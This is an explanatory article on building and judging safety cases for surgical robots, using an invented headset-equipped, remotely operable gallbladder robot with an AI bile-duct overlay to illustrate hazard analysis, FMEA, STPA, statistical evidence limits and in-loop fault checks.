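# Making and Judging the Safety Case for Surgical Robots with Immersive Displays, Remote Control and AI

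## How a surgical robot works and what a safety case is

A surgical robot is a software-controlled system that a surgeon uses to move instruments inside a patient. The surgeon sits at a console, watches a magnified three-dimensional image of the operating field and moves two hand controls. A few metres away, mechanical arms at the bedside move a camera and slender instruments that enter the body through small incisions. The best-known surgical robot is the da Vinci, which Intuitive Surgical has sold since 1999. Surgeons commonly use these robots for gallbladder removal, hysterectomy and prostate removal. They would otherwise do these operations through a large incision or by laparoscopy, in which they work through small incisions with a camera and long hand-held instruments.

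The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, uses the term "robotically assisted surgical device" for a surgical robot. The agency explains in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, a web page for patients and doctors, that "robot" is not strictly correct because the machine cannot operate on anyone unless a person is directly controlling it. How far that remains true depends on how much of the decision-making and movement a maker assigns to AI functions, the parts of a device whose behaviour comes from training on data.

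Before anyone sells a surgical robot, somebody has to show that it is safe enough to use. An invented robot for gallbladder removal will serve as the example. Its surgeon wears a headset instead of looking into a fixed viewer, an AI function marks the bile duct on the picture, and the hospital can choose to let a surgeon operate the robot from another building. Every figure given for this robot is also invented.

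### One movement, out and back

Suppose the surgeon wants to move the tip of a dissecting instrument 5 mm to the left to free a strand of fat from the duct that leads out of the gallbladder.

The surgeon's thumb and forefinger hold a control at the end of a jointed linkage. A sensor in each joint measures its angle, and the console's computer works out from the angles where the hand is and which way it points, roughly a thousand times a second. The software uses changes in the hand's position, because the surgeon can press a pedal to disconnect the controls, bring both hands back to a comfortable place and carry on. In its simplest form the rule is

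tip movement = s × R × hand movement

where s is a scale factor and R is a rotation that lines up the directions of the hand with the directions of the picture. Thanks to R, left for the hand is left on the screen wherever the camera happens to point. With s set to one third, the surgeon moves the hand 15 mm and the tip goes 5 mm.

Hands also tremble, at about 8 to 12 cycles a second, while deliberate surgical movements are mostly much slower. So the software lets slow movement through and damps fast movement. A very simple filter that starts to cut in at 6 cycles a second roughly halves a tremor of 10 cycles a second. Together with the scaling, that reduces 0.3 mm of shake at the hand to about 0.05 mm at the tip. The same filter delays the deliberate movement by about 27 milliseconds. Makers use more advanced filters, but smoothing nearly always adds some delay, and makers have to account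 for latency, the delay between a surgeon's movement and the sight of its result.

Next the software calculates which joint angles in the arm and the instrument will put the tip where the surgeon wants it. The arm swings the instrument's shaft about a fixed point at the incision so that it doesn't drag on the body wall. If the tip lies 100 mm beyond that point, moving it 5 mm sideways means tilting the shaft by just under three degrees, with the outer end going the opposite way. Surgeons have to learn this reversal for ordinary laparoscopy, but here the software corrects for it. Motors then swing the instrument and pull thin cables inside the shaft to bend a small wrist near its tip.

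In the usual design, sensors on the motors let the software correct any difference between the commanded and measured positions. But cables stretch a little and shafts flex, so the instrument's tip may be slightly away from where the software calculates it to be. The surgeon, who is part of the control system, corrects the difference by eye without thinking about it.

The picture returns to the surgeon by a separate path. The endoscope, a rod-shaped camera, has two lenses side by side, and the machine sends one image to each eye so that the surgeon sees depth. Overlays, which are computer-drawn information such as the outline of an organ, are added to the picture along this path. The example device would draw its bile duct there. A mark that appears late or a few millimetres out of place looks as sharp as a correct one.

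According to the FDA, the hardware usually comes in separate units, which are the console, a bedside cart with three or four hinged arms (called the patient cart from here on), and another cart for supporting equipment. This last cart holds equipment such as the light source, the suction pumps and the electrosurgical unit, which supplies current for cutting and sealing tissue. An assistant stays at the patient's side to change instruments and clear the view.

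The surgeon gains a steadier hand and a magnified 3D view but gives up a good deal, and touch is the most discussed loss. A surgeon with a hand-held laparoscopic instrument feels some of the tissue's resistance through the shaft. Most da Vinci systems in use transmit none of it, and surgeons learn to judge force by watching how far tissue stretches or how pale it turns. The newest model, the da Vinci 5, can take instruments that measure force and push back on the surgeon's hand. These instruments fit no other da Vinci, according to Intuitive's quarterly report for the period to 30 June 2026. The FDA cleared the da Vinci 5 in March 2024 with a contraindication on force feedback in hysterectomy and in myomectomy, the removal of fibroids from the womb. The European certificate of July 2025 did not include force feedback, and the company is still seeking approval for it there. Because the acceptance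 of this one feature depends on the operation and the country, the claim that the da Vinci 5 is safe is too vague to check.

A surgeon looking into a viewer also loses sight of the room. They cannot see the anaesthetist's monitor, or two robot arms about to collide above the patient, and depend on colleagues to speak up. A headset may make this worse, or better if it can show the room on request. The surgeon is also no longer scrubbed and gloved at the bedside, so if an artery tears, somebody else has to react first. The team may have to detach the robot's arms before anyone can open the abdomen.

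### How many are in use

Surgeons did about 3,153,000 operations with da Vinci systems in 2025, 18% more than in 2024, according to preliminary figures from Intuitive, the company that makes them. Hospitals had 11,710 of the systems on 30 June 2026, 12% more than a year earlier, Intuitive (2026) reported with its second-quarter results. The pace has since passed 10,000 operations a day, according to *What Intuitive Surgical (ISRG) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call* (Bannon, 2026).

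The competition is much smaller. Medtronic (2026) received US clearance for its Hugo system in urology in December 2025 and has applied for clearance in general surgery and gynaecology. Hugo has been on sale in Europe since 2021, and Medtronic says it has been used in tens of thousands of operations worldwide, according to MedTech Dive. The FDA cleared Versius Plus, from the British firm CMR Surgical, at about the same time as Hugo (Alexander, 2025, *CMR, Medtronic secure FDA nod for robotic surgical systems*). In July 2026 Johnson & Johnson (2026) announced US authorisation for Ottava, whose arms are part of the operating table. The FDA (2026) placed Ottava under a regulation for integrated operating tables, and its permitted uses include gallbladder removal (Iversen, 2026, *Johnson & Johnson gets FDA nod for OTTAVA robotic surgical system*). For now, most of what is known about surgical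 robots in ordinary use comes from one company's product.

### Hazard, harm, risk

Safety engineers use a few everyday words in narrow senses. A hazard is a source of possible injury, and a harm is the injury itself. A hazardous situation, in which somebody is exposed to the hazard, usually comes between the two. Risk is the probability of the harm combined with its severity.

To remove a gallbladder, the surgeon closes and cuts the short duct that connects it to the main bile duct. The main bile duct carries bile from the liver to the gut and must stay intact, but the two ducts can look alike in a swollen, scarred abdomen. On the example device, an overlay that marks the wrong place is a hazard. The hazardous situation arises when the surgeon is about to cut while relying on that mark. The harm is a severed main bile duct, which can mean infection, further operations and lasting liver damage.

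To use invented numbers, suppose the overlay is badly misplaced in one operation out of 200, and in one out of 100 of those the surgeon fails to notice and cuts the wrong duct. The probability of harm is 1/200 × 1/100, or one in 20,000 operations. The maker can lower it by improving the overlay or by making errors easier to spot. But after a year of good results, surgeons may come to trust the overlay and stop checking it. If they then miss the error and cut the wrong duct in one out of ten of those operations, the probability rises to one in 2,000, even though the software hasn't changed.

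### The safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. People commonly set it out as claims, arguments and evidence. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe a claim as a true-or-false statement about some object, evidence as an artefact that establishes facts, and the argument as the bridge between the two. Here is a small one for the example device:

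- Claim: when the surgeon takes off the headset, the instruments stop within 2 mm.
- Argument: the software passes on hand movements only while a sensor in the headset detects a face. When that signal disappears the arms stop within 0.1 seconds, and a tip at its top speed of 20 mm a second travels 2 mm in that time.
- Evidence: in 500 bench tests on the finished device, engineers removed the headset or unplugged its sensor while moving the hand controls, and the arms stopped in time on every occasion.

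The argument looks convincing but has gaps. It doesn't justify the 2 mm figure, which may be too much next to a bile duct. It covers a signal that disappears but not a sensor that sticks at "face present", which would leave the arms live. The 500 successful tests are also weaker evidence than they seem. By a standard rule of thumb, if a test never fails in n independent trials, the failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence. For 500 trials that is 0.6%. If surgeons take the headset off four times in each operation, the tests cannot rule out a failure in roughly one operation out of 40.

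The maker might respond by running thousands more tests or by adding a second sensor that works on a different principle, and either response would change the argument. An engineer could have found the same gaps in a folder of test reports, but only after working out what the tests were supposed to prove.

A full safety case is a tree of such triples. The top claim is broad, such as that the robot is acceptably safe for gallbladder removal by trained surgeons in a hospital with a given kind of network. The claims below it are narrower and cover the arms, the display, the link and the people. Each branch ends in a piece of evidence.

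A serious objection to safety cases is that somebody who sets out to argue that a system is safe will tend to find that it is. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review that reported in 2009, called the safety case a lamentable job and found that the people who produced it had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe anyway. The usual remedy is to have someone independent attack the case and to demand a separate argument that the list of hazards is complete. Both help, but neither does much when an organisation just wants to finish the paperwork.

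### Which rules ask for one

Safety cases developed in industries where a single accident can kill many people. Britain made them compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, and the nuclear, rail and defence industries use them too. They came to medical devices through the infusion pump, which feeds drugs and fluids into a patient at a set rate.

The FDA was receiving reports of infusion pumps with software errors, failed alarms, flat batteries and broken parts, and of pumps that delivered too much or too little. Manufacturers listed some problems as unknown because they could not identify them, and later analysis traced many of these to design problems that could have been corrected during the design process. The agency published draft guidance in April 2010 and ran a beta test of the new format. The FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), a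 paper supporting the agency's request to collect the information, mentions this test. The final guidance, the FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), came out in December 2014. When it announced the guidance, the FDA (2014) presented safety assurance cases, its name for safety cases, as one method of making pumps safer.

The FDA's guidance defines claim, argument and evidence much as above, and adds advice based on the agency's experience of reviewing safety cases. It advises makers to write the case while they design the device, since fixing a finished design costs more, and to keep it up to date for as long as the pump is in use. They should be able to trace every hazardous situation to at least one control and show that each control works in the final design. They should also make a separate argument, which the agency calls a confidence case, that the hazard analysis is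 complete. FDA reviewers check the arguments against reports from pumps already on the market.

The agency's guidance also defines a pump system broadly, to include the tubing, the network, the room, the patient and the user. A maker should state whether anyone can control the pump remotely and, if so, what protects the patient. Someone preparing a safety case for a remotely operated surgical robot could reuse most of this with few changes.

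They would be doing it by choice, though, because the guidance covers only infusion pumps, and even for pumps it is advice. The FDA uses "should" in such documents for things it suggests or recommends but does not require. The guidance is still the clear precedent among medical device rules for asking for a safety case by name. The nearest British parallel is DCB0129, an NHS standard for health IT systems, under which manufacturers have had to write a clinical safety case report.

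Medical device makers around the world follow ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management, under which they keep a risk management file. The file holds the plan, the hazards with their estimated risks, the measures taken against each, the evidence that those measures work, and a judgement on the risk that remains. European law requires makers to run a risk management system of this kind, and the FDA's 2023 guidance on device software recommends including a risk management file in US submissions. None of the three explicitly requires or recommends a safety case.

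A safety case uses nearly the same raw material as a risk management file, so a maker with a good file has done most of the work. But the file tends to lack the reasoning that connects its parts. It is organised hazard by hazard, and some of the worst problems with a surgical robot come from hazards in combination. For example, a slightly late picture and a slightly misplaced overlay may each be tolerable alone, but may not be when they occur together and the surgeon cannot feel the tissue. A safety case has a natural place to consider such combinations, while a risk table can include them if somebody thinks to add a row.

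AI functions complicate both. Lee and colleagues point out that classical safety cases assume a system built to a specification, whose behaviour stays the same until the next design change. Developers of generative AI discover many of its abilities only after training, and suppliers may update a model without asking the company that built a product on it. The bile duct overlay is easier to assess, because its maker can freeze the model before release and compare its marks with those of experienced surgeons. But this comparison lacks a firm ground truth, a problem Lee and colleagues also describe. In the hardest operations, where surgeons would most want help, fat and scar tissue bury the duct and the experts may disagree about where it is.

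### Why surgical robots are a good place to learn

Makers of other AI-assisted and immersive devices face the same task with far less experience to draw on. Surgical robots have been in ordinary use for more than 25 years, and surgeons had operated on more than 20 million patients with da Vinci systems by the end of 2025, according to Intuitive's *20 Million Patients Benefit from da Vinci Surgery Globally* (2026). Not all of that experience applies to the current machines, because Intuitive has released several generations since 1999, and the da Vinci 5 dates only from 2024.

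Manufacturers and hospitals have to report certain malfunctions, injuries and deaths to the FDA, and anyone can search the reports in a database called MAUDE. Few industries that use headsets or AI assistants have anything comparable. Most reports on surgical robots concern malfunctions such as broken components or image problems, generally without injury. The FDA acknowledges that some reports are duplicates or inaccurate, and that it is often impossible to tell from a report alone whether the device caused the event.

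The surgeon stands between the software and the patient, much as a radiologist stands between an AI reading of a scan and the diagnosis. Surgeons catch errors, which makes the device safer than its software alone, but they can also be misled, distracted or badly trained. The FDA does not supervise their training and leaves it to manufacturers, doctors and hospitals. Good surgeons also hide faults by correcting them. A surgeon who notices an instrument drifting by half a millimetre corrects it and carries on, and will hardly ever file a report. A fault that surgeons correct every day may therefore go unrecorded until one of them fails to correct it.

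## Stating the claim and finding the hazards

Because surgeons correct many faults without reporting them, a maker cannot rely on complaints to learn what is dangerous about a robot. The maker has to look for hazards before anyone uses the robot on a patient, and it needs a precise statement of what the robot is for to know where to look.

The invented gallbladder robot has a patient cart with four arms, one for the endoscope and three for instruments. Pressing a button switches the headset's view from the operating field to the room, using cameras on the front of the headset. For remote use, the console can be up to 50 km away, connected by a private network. A second surgeon always stays scrubbed at the bedside.

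The maker starts with the top claim and breaks it into narrower claims until each can be checked directly against evidence. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) use this method in their argument templates for autonomous systems.

The definition of intended use in ISO 14971, the risk management standard that ISO (2019) publishes, is a good checklist for the wording. Its typical elements are the medical condition, the patients, the part of the body, the users, the place of use and the way the device works. It doesn't include a comparator, and "safe enough" means little without one. With a comparator added, the top claim might read:

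> When the device is used to remove the gallbladder of an adult with gallstones or an inflamed gallbladder, major bile duct injuries are no more frequent than in laparoscopic surgery on similar patients, and the device itself causes serious injury in fewer than 1 in 1,000 operations. This claim covers only operations in which the surgeon has passed the maker's training, a second surgeon is at the bedside and, for remote use, the network meets the maker's specification.

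The wording leaves out children and patients with gallbladder cancer. It also leaves out a short-staffed hospital that lets the bedside surgeon cover two operating rooms at once, but the maker must still consider that case because ISO 14971 requires makers to consider reasonably foreseeable misuse. This is use that the maker did not intend but that can result from predictable human behaviour.

The choice of comparator matters a great deal. *Comparative Safety of Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy* (Kalata, Thumma and colleagues, 2023) covered about a million gallbladder removals under Medicare, the US insurance programme mainly for people over 65. Bile duct injuries that needed surgical reconstruction followed 0.7% of robotic operations and 0.2% of laparoscopic ones. Using regional differences in the uptake of robotic surgery to allow for unrecorded differences between patients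 narrowed the gap to 0.4% against 0.2%. In a later analysis, *Patient Complexity and Bile Duct Injury After Robotic-Assisted vs Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, the robotic rate was about three times the laparoscopic rate in low-, medium- and high-risk patients alike.

Other studies report much lower injury rates. *Robotic Cholecystectomy*, a review by Mukadam, Dang and colleagues (2026), cites recent series in which major injuries followed 0.0 to 0.1% of robotic operations by experienced surgeons. A new robot with an injury rate of 0.4% would therefore have a lower rate than the robots in the Medicare records, a higher rate than those in the recent series, and twice the rate for laparoscopy. The top claim compares the robot with laparoscopy because most of these patients would otherwise have that operation.

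### The branches of the claim

The maker can split the top claim into six branches. The limits in the table are invented.

| Branch | What the maker has to show | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | The instruments follow the surgeon's hands to within 1 mm, and stop within 2 mm after a fault | Bench tests, some with deliberate faults |
| Display | The picture gives true depth and runs no more than 0.1 seconds late | Measurements, and tasks on models |
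| Remote link | Surgeons work as well over the network as beside the patient, and the bedside surgeon can take over within a minute | Network tests and simulated operations |
| AI overlay | The mark lies within 3 mm of the main bile duct or does not appear | Recorded operations on which experts have marked the duct |
| Surgeon | Trained surgeons use the device correctly, notice its errors and recover from them | Simulated operations with whole teams |
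| Clinical outcome | Patients do no worse than after laparoscopic surgery | Trials and registries |

The first five branches give reasons to expect few injuries, and the sixth is a count of injuries. The split needs its own justification, because a device can meet all of the first five claims and still be dangerous. Suppose an assistant pulls on the gallbladder and the tissue, including the bile duct, moves at 20 mm a second. If the picture is 0.1 seconds late, the duct is 2 mm from where the surgeon sees it. If the mark is also 3 mm out in the same direction, the duct is 5 mm from the mark, which is most of the width of a normal main bile duct. Bloomfield and colleagues use the term "side claim" for the statement that the narrower claims together are enough to support the broader one. Here the side claim would have to include a limit on the combined error.

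They also recommend writing down the reasons for doubting each claim, which they call defeaters, and then either answering them or changing the claim. *Learning Curve for Robotic-Assisted Cholecystectomy*, a study of US operations from 2010 to 2019, provides a defeater for the surgeon branch. Surgeons needed between 300 and 450 robotic gallbladder removals to match the laparoscopic rate of bile duct injury, and 87% of them had done fewer than ten. If the maker's training consists of a simulator course and 20 supervised operations, the maker has to explain why that is enough.

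The safety case for an artificial pancreas, a device that predicts blood glucose in people with type 1 diabetes and doses insulin to match, is a useful model for the AI overlay. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022) divides that case into two parts. One argues that the dosing is safe if the predictions are accurate, and the other argues that the predictions are accurate. The robot's maker could likewise argue that surgeons operate safely if the mark is within 3 mm or absent, and test the AI function separately against that limit. The maker could then replace the AI model without reopening the whole case. But the paper does not develop the claim that the learned part is safe once it is inside the device. For the robot, that claim would have to cover surgeons who stop checking the mark.

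### Risk management step by step

ISO 14971 sets out the steps in order, and ISO confirmed the 2019 edition as current in March 2025. The maker begins with a plan that states which risks it will accept. The standard requires objective criteria for this choice but does not set the acceptable levels, so two makers can both follow it and accept different risks. Suppose this maker's limit for a lasting injury from any one hazard is 1 in 10,000 operations.

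The maker then begins the risk analysis by writing down the intended use, the foreseeable misuse and the features that affect safety, such as instruments that carry electric current and a headset that covers the surgeon's eyes. From these it identifies the hazards and hazardous situations, and estimates the probability and severity of each harm. For the misplaced bile duct mark, the earlier estimate was one severed duct in 20,000 operations, rising to one in 2,000 once surgeons stop checking.

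The maker then compares each estimate with its criteria. The first estimate passes and the second fails, so the verdict depends on whether the maker assumes surgeons are in their first month with the robot or their second year. It should assume the second year, because surgeons at that stage will treat most patients.

If a risk is unacceptable, the maker must control it. The standard's order of preference is to change the design, then add a protective measure, then give information or training. For example, changing the software so that it draws no mark when it cannot detect the duct clearly is better than putting a warning in the manual. The maker must check that the change is in the finished device and works, then estimate the remaining risk. If that risk is still too high and no further control is practicable, the maker must show that the medical benefit outweighs it.

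The maker must also look for risks that the control creates. A surgeon who is used to seeing the duct marked may assume that no mark means no duct, and cut. One remedy is for the software to display a message when it cannot find the duct, but that message needs its own analysis.

After judging each risk, the maker judges the total. Thirty hazards that each injure one patient in 20,000 would all meet the limit of 1 in 10,000, but together they would injure about one patient in 670, more than the top claim allows. Since 2019 the standard has required the maker to describe in the plan how it will judge this overall risk, and the criteria can differ from those for single hazards. The maker then reviews whether it has carried out the plan, releases the device, and keeps collecting information while the device is in use.

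### Scoring the ways that parts can fail

The usual bottom-up method for finding hazards is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers go through the parts of a device, write down how each could fail and what would follow, and score the failures to decide which to fix first. Arjang Hourtash, an engineer at Intuitive, described the company's approach in his slides *Safety For Surgical Robotics* (2009). Intuitive's engineers multiplied scores for a failure's probability, severity and detection, and the result had to stay under a threshold. The failures included a faulty sensor, a broken communication link and a snapped cable. The company also worked from the top down, starting from what could go wrong for the patient, such as uncontrolled motion.

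FMEA scales commonly run from 1 to 10, and a high detection score means a failure is hard to detect. The scores below for the gallbladder robot and the threshold of 150 are invented.

| Failure | Probability | Severity | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lamp ages and the picture slowly darkens | 8 | 3 | 7 | 168 |
| A joint sensor gives a believable but wrong angle, and the arm drives an instrument into an artery | 2 | 10 | 7 | 140 |
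| A cable snaps and an instrument's wrist goes limp | 5 | 5 | 3 | 75 |
| The remote link drops for one second | 7 | 4 | 2 | 56 |

The maker would have to act on the lamp and could leave the sensor alone.

The lamp may deserve to come first if the sensor fails rarely enough, but the products cannot settle this because the scores are only ranks. Suppose a probability score of 8 stands for a failure in one operation in 50 and a score of 2 for one in 50,000. The lamp then fails 1,000 times as often as the sensor, but its score is only four times as high. Likewise, severity scores of 10 and 3 do not reflect how much worse a death is than a pause to change a lamp. The first distortion understates the lamp's risk and the second understates the sensor's, and nobody can tell from the products which is larger.

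Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) explain in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* that multiplying three scores from 1 to 10 can produce only 120 different products between 1 and 1,000, and that many of those come from quite different combinations. For example, with severity as the first score, 3 × 8 × 8 and 8 × 3 × 8 both equal 192, but one more point of severity raises the first to 256 and the second to 216.

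The detection score causes a separate problem on a robot, because it can improve without making the patient safer. If the maker adds an alarm that sounds when the joint sensor disagrees with a second sensor, the detection score might fall from 7 to 2 and the product from 140 to 40. But the alarm helps only if it stops the arm or gives the surgeon time to react, and the score would improve even if the alarm sounded after the instrument had gone through the artery.

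Car makers have moved away from multiplying the scores. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) gives the example of a life-threatening failure and a barely noticeable one that both score 120, as 10 × 6 × 2 and 2 × 6 × 10. A handbook that the American and German car industries issued in 2019 instead uses a table that gives most weight to severity. The table rates the first failure as high priority and the second as low, and it would rate the robot's joint sensor failure as high. The change need not create more work. Barsalou simulated 10,000 sets of scores and found that acting on the high and medium ratings required no more actions than using a threshold of 100. A robot maker could be stricter still and include a separate argument in the safety case for every failure that can be fatal, whatever its score.

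No scoring rule helps with a failure that nobody thought of. Shebl and colleagues asked two hospital teams to analyse how their wards used two antibiotics, and compared the results with 22 reported incidents. Neither team had listed the most common kind of incident, a missed dose, which accounted for seven of the 22, even though both teams knew the work well. The sample is small, and incident reports are patchy.

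### Unsafe commands from working parts

Some accidents happen although no part has failed. For example, an instrument might move while the surgeon has turned to answer the anaesthetist and nobody is watching it. Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, is a four-step method for finding how such accidents could happen. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) treats safety as a matter of control. People and software give commands based on what they believe about the situation, and a command can be dangerous because the belief is wrong.

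The first step is to name the losses to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. The loss here is an injury to the patient. In STPA a hazard is a state of the whole system, so the term is narrower than in ISO 14971, and a faulty sensor would count as a cause. Alemzadeh, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems*, reviewed almost 1,500 accident reports and the design of RAVEN II, a research robot with open-source software. They arrived at three hazards:

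- Arms or instruments move to an unintended place, at an unintended speed or at an unintended time.
- Arms or instruments collide or come under unintended stress.
- The robot becomes unavailable or stops responding during an operation.

The surgeon's glance away belongs under the first. Leveson and Thomas advise against the word "unintended" because it doesn't specify the condition to prevent, so a better wording is that an instrument moves inside the patient while the surgeon cannot see it. The corresponding design rule is that instruments must not move unless the surgeon can see them.

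In the second step, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what. The surgeon commands the software through the hand controls and a pedal, and the software commands the motors. The surgeon gets the picture as feedback, and the software gets the joint angles. The software's only information about the surgeon's attention comes from the headset sensor that detects a face.

The third step takes each command and asks when it would be unsafe, which can happen in four ways. For the command that holds the arms still, they are:

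| Way | Example on the gallbladder robot |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | The surgeon switches the headset to the room, and the software does not hold the arms |
| The command itself does harm | The software holds the arms while the surgeon is closing a bleeding artery |
| The command comes at the wrong time | The software holds the arms half a second after the room appears |
| The command lasts too long or stops too soon | The software releases the arms before the picture of the operating field has returned |

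The fourth step is to find reasons why each of these might happen. In one scenario for the first row, the surgeon presses the button, sees the anaesthetist and starts to talk, with one hand still on a control. The hand drifts 30 mm, and at a scale of one third the instrument moves 10 mm. The surgeon is still wearing the headset, so the sensor correctly detects a face, and the software continues as if the surgeon were watching the instruments.

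An FMEA would cover a face sensor that sticks at "face present", but here the sensor is working, so there is no failure to list. The fault is the assumption that a sensor that detects the head also detects attention. That holds for a fixed viewer, because the surgeon has to take their head out of it to look at the room. A headset moves with the head, so the sensor still detects a face when the surgeon looks away. The small safety case that the instruments stop within 2 mm when the surgeon takes off the headset could be sound, and the patient would still be injured.

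*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) describes a similar case from spaceflight. A lander's legs vibrated as they unfolded, and the computer received a false touchdown signal and shut off the thruster while the lander was still in the air.

People can hold wrong beliefs too. A surgeon who trained on another robot whose arms freeze whenever the view changes may expect the same here. *Safe human–robot interaction in medical robotics* (Georgilas, Dagnino and Dogramadzi) applies STPA to a robot for setting broken bones, paying particular attention to the hazards that people in the control loop create, and derives design requirements from the results. Two computers can also hold conflicting records. On RAVEN II, the control software and a separate safety controller each record whether the surgeon's foot is on the pedal, and Alemzadeh and colleagues classify motor commands sent while the two records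 differ as unsafe.

To keep the arms from moving while the surgeon glances at the room, the maker could let them move only while the headset displays the live operating field, and add an eye tracker to check that the surgeon is looking at it. The maker then repeats the hazard analysis with the new parts included. If the eye tracker lost a squinting surgeon's gaze during a bleed, for example, the arms would stop moving.

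STPA gives no probabilities, so it cannot show which of a hundred scenarios deserves the most effort. The evidence that it finds more than older methods also comes largely from its supporters. Alemzadeh and colleagues state that it identifies causes that FMEA misses, but they cite an MIT master's thesis and a book by Leveson, who co-wrote their paper. They did use the causes that STPA found to choose which faults to inject into RAVEN II's software.

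### How much evidence a limit needs

Once a hazard has a limit, the maker can work out how much testing would support it. The rule of three, which gave the bound on the 500 headset tests, comes from a short calculation. Suppose that the device seriously injures a proportion p of patients. The chance of n operations in a row without such an injury is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that the results leave open, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance has fallen to 5%:

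(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. To support a limit of 1 in 1,000, the maker therefore needs about 3,000 operations without an injury from the device.

Surgeons have often drawn bolder conclusions from far fewer operations. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule of three to well-known reports of laparoscopic appendix and gallbladder removals. None of the reports included a major blood vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. The true rate could still have been as high as 0.4% in one report and 12% in another.

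Three thousand operations is also a minimum. A single injury raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, and the maker then needs some 4,700 operations. A device with a true rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the limit, has only a 37% chance of completing 3,000 operations without an injury. For a 90% chance, the true rate has to be about 1 in 28,000. The calculation also assumes that the operations are independent and alike, so 3,000 operations by ten experts are weak evidence about beginners.

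The rule does not work for the other half of the top claim, because bile duct injuries also happen in operations without a robot. At the Medicare rate of 0.2%, 3,000 laparoscopic operations would produce about six. So the maker has to compare two groups. By the standard formula, it would need about 25,000 patients in each to have an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of one injury per 1,000 operations.

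### Why tests of separate parts carry much of the argument

No maker will run a trial of 50,000 patients before selling a gallbladder robot, and it would be wrong to expose thousands of people to a hazard just to count the injuries. Makers can instead break the path to an injury into steps and measure each step where testing is cheap and harmless.

In the example of the glance at the room, with invented figures, the surgeon switches the view with a hand on the controls once in each operation. The software wrongly lets the arms move in fewer than 1 in 1,000 of those switches, and 1 in 20 of the resulting movements injures the patient, so there is less than one injury in 20,000 operations. Showing this by counting injuries would take 60,000 operations without an injury. The software's rate of 1 in 1,000 can be tested on the bench with 3,000 switches and no wrongful movement, which would take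 about 17 hours on a rig that switches the view every 20 seconds.

The shortcut works only if the test runs differ from one another. Software given the same input 3,000 times will do the same thing each time, which amounts to little more than one test, so the rig has to vary the hand movements, the timing and the load on the computer. Multiplying is also valid only if each figure allows for what happened in the earlier steps. If the software tends to fail when the computer is overloaded, and the picture freezes at the same moment, the surgeon is less likely to notice the movement in time, so the 1 in 20 figure is too low. It is also the weakest figure, because it comes from models, animal tissue or expert judgement.

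Adding up the bounds for the branches can overstate the total risk. Each bound from the rule of three is pessimistic by design, and *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds compounds the pessimism beyond the 5% level of each one. With 30 hazards, the sum could exceed the limit even if the device is well within it.

In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback prefer a Bayesian calculation, which updates what is already known with the new results. They argue that it is better to be "candid than conservative" and to use all the available information, such as results from an earlier model. Using a supposedly neutral starting point still involves a choice. After 3,000 trials without a failure, one common neutral assumption puts the expected failure rate at about 1 in 3,000, and another at about 1 in 6,000.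 The drawback is that the maker usually picks the starting point and stands to gain from an optimistic one, so a reviewer can ask for the answer under several starting points, including a sceptical one.

Data from early operations can also replace figures that the bench tests had to assume. A first study of 300 operations cannot show that the injury rate is below 1 in 1,000, because even with no injuries the true rate could be as high as 1 in 100. But the robot's logs from those operations will show how often surgeons switch to the view of the room with a hand still on the controls. If they do it five times per operation instead of the assumed once, the estimated risk from that hazard is five times higher, and the maker learns this before anyone is hurt.

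## Keeping faults from reaching the patient

The table of branches requires the gallbladder robot's instruments to follow the surgeon's hands to within 1 mm and to stop within 2 mm after a fault. Meeting the second limit depends on checks inside the control loop, the cycle in which software reads the sensors, calculates each motor's command and sends it. On RAVEN II, the open research robot, the cycle takes one millisecond.

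Intuitive's manuals describe how a da Vinci behaves after a fault, and a few slides and recall notices show parts of the mechanism. But the company has not published its code, its circuits or the thresholds at which its checks act, which is why much of this section describes RAVEN II instead.

### The checks inside the loop

Hourtash's 2009 slides on da Vinci safety trace a signal from sensor to motor. The software checks that a reading is physically possible, that the sensor is working and that the message arrived intact. It then compares the reading with a second sensor and with a mathematical model of the arm. If these checks pass, it calculates a motor command and checks it against a separate calculation, fixed limits and the model. The software stores yes-or-no signals as patterns, such as 10100101 for "true", so that one flipped bit cannot turn "stop" into "go".

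**Duplicate joint sensors.** The maker has to decide how far two sensors on a joint may disagree before the arm stops. If the tip is 100 mm beyond the incision, a one-degree error moves it 1.7 mm, so the 1 mm limit allows a disagreement of less than 0.6 degrees. Cables stretch and sensors are noisy, so a much tighter tolerance would stop the robot needlessly.

When two sensors disagree, the software can detect that one is wrong but not which, so it has to stop the arm. Intuitive Surgical's *Faults on the da Vinci Xi Surgical System Patient Cart Arms* (2015) reports that a faulty batch of secondary sensors, which only check the primary ones, was failing early and causing arms to stop. The company knew of no injuries. If the fault persisted, the team could carry on with three arms, abandon the operation or convert it to another technique.

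**Limits on speed and force.** The gallbladder robot's software limits each tip to 20 mm a second. It limits force indirectly by capping the current to each motor, because a motor's turning force rises with its current. This cap is crude because an arm strong enough to hold up the edge of the liver can also tear a bile duct. Both limits also fail if an error arises after the software has applied them.

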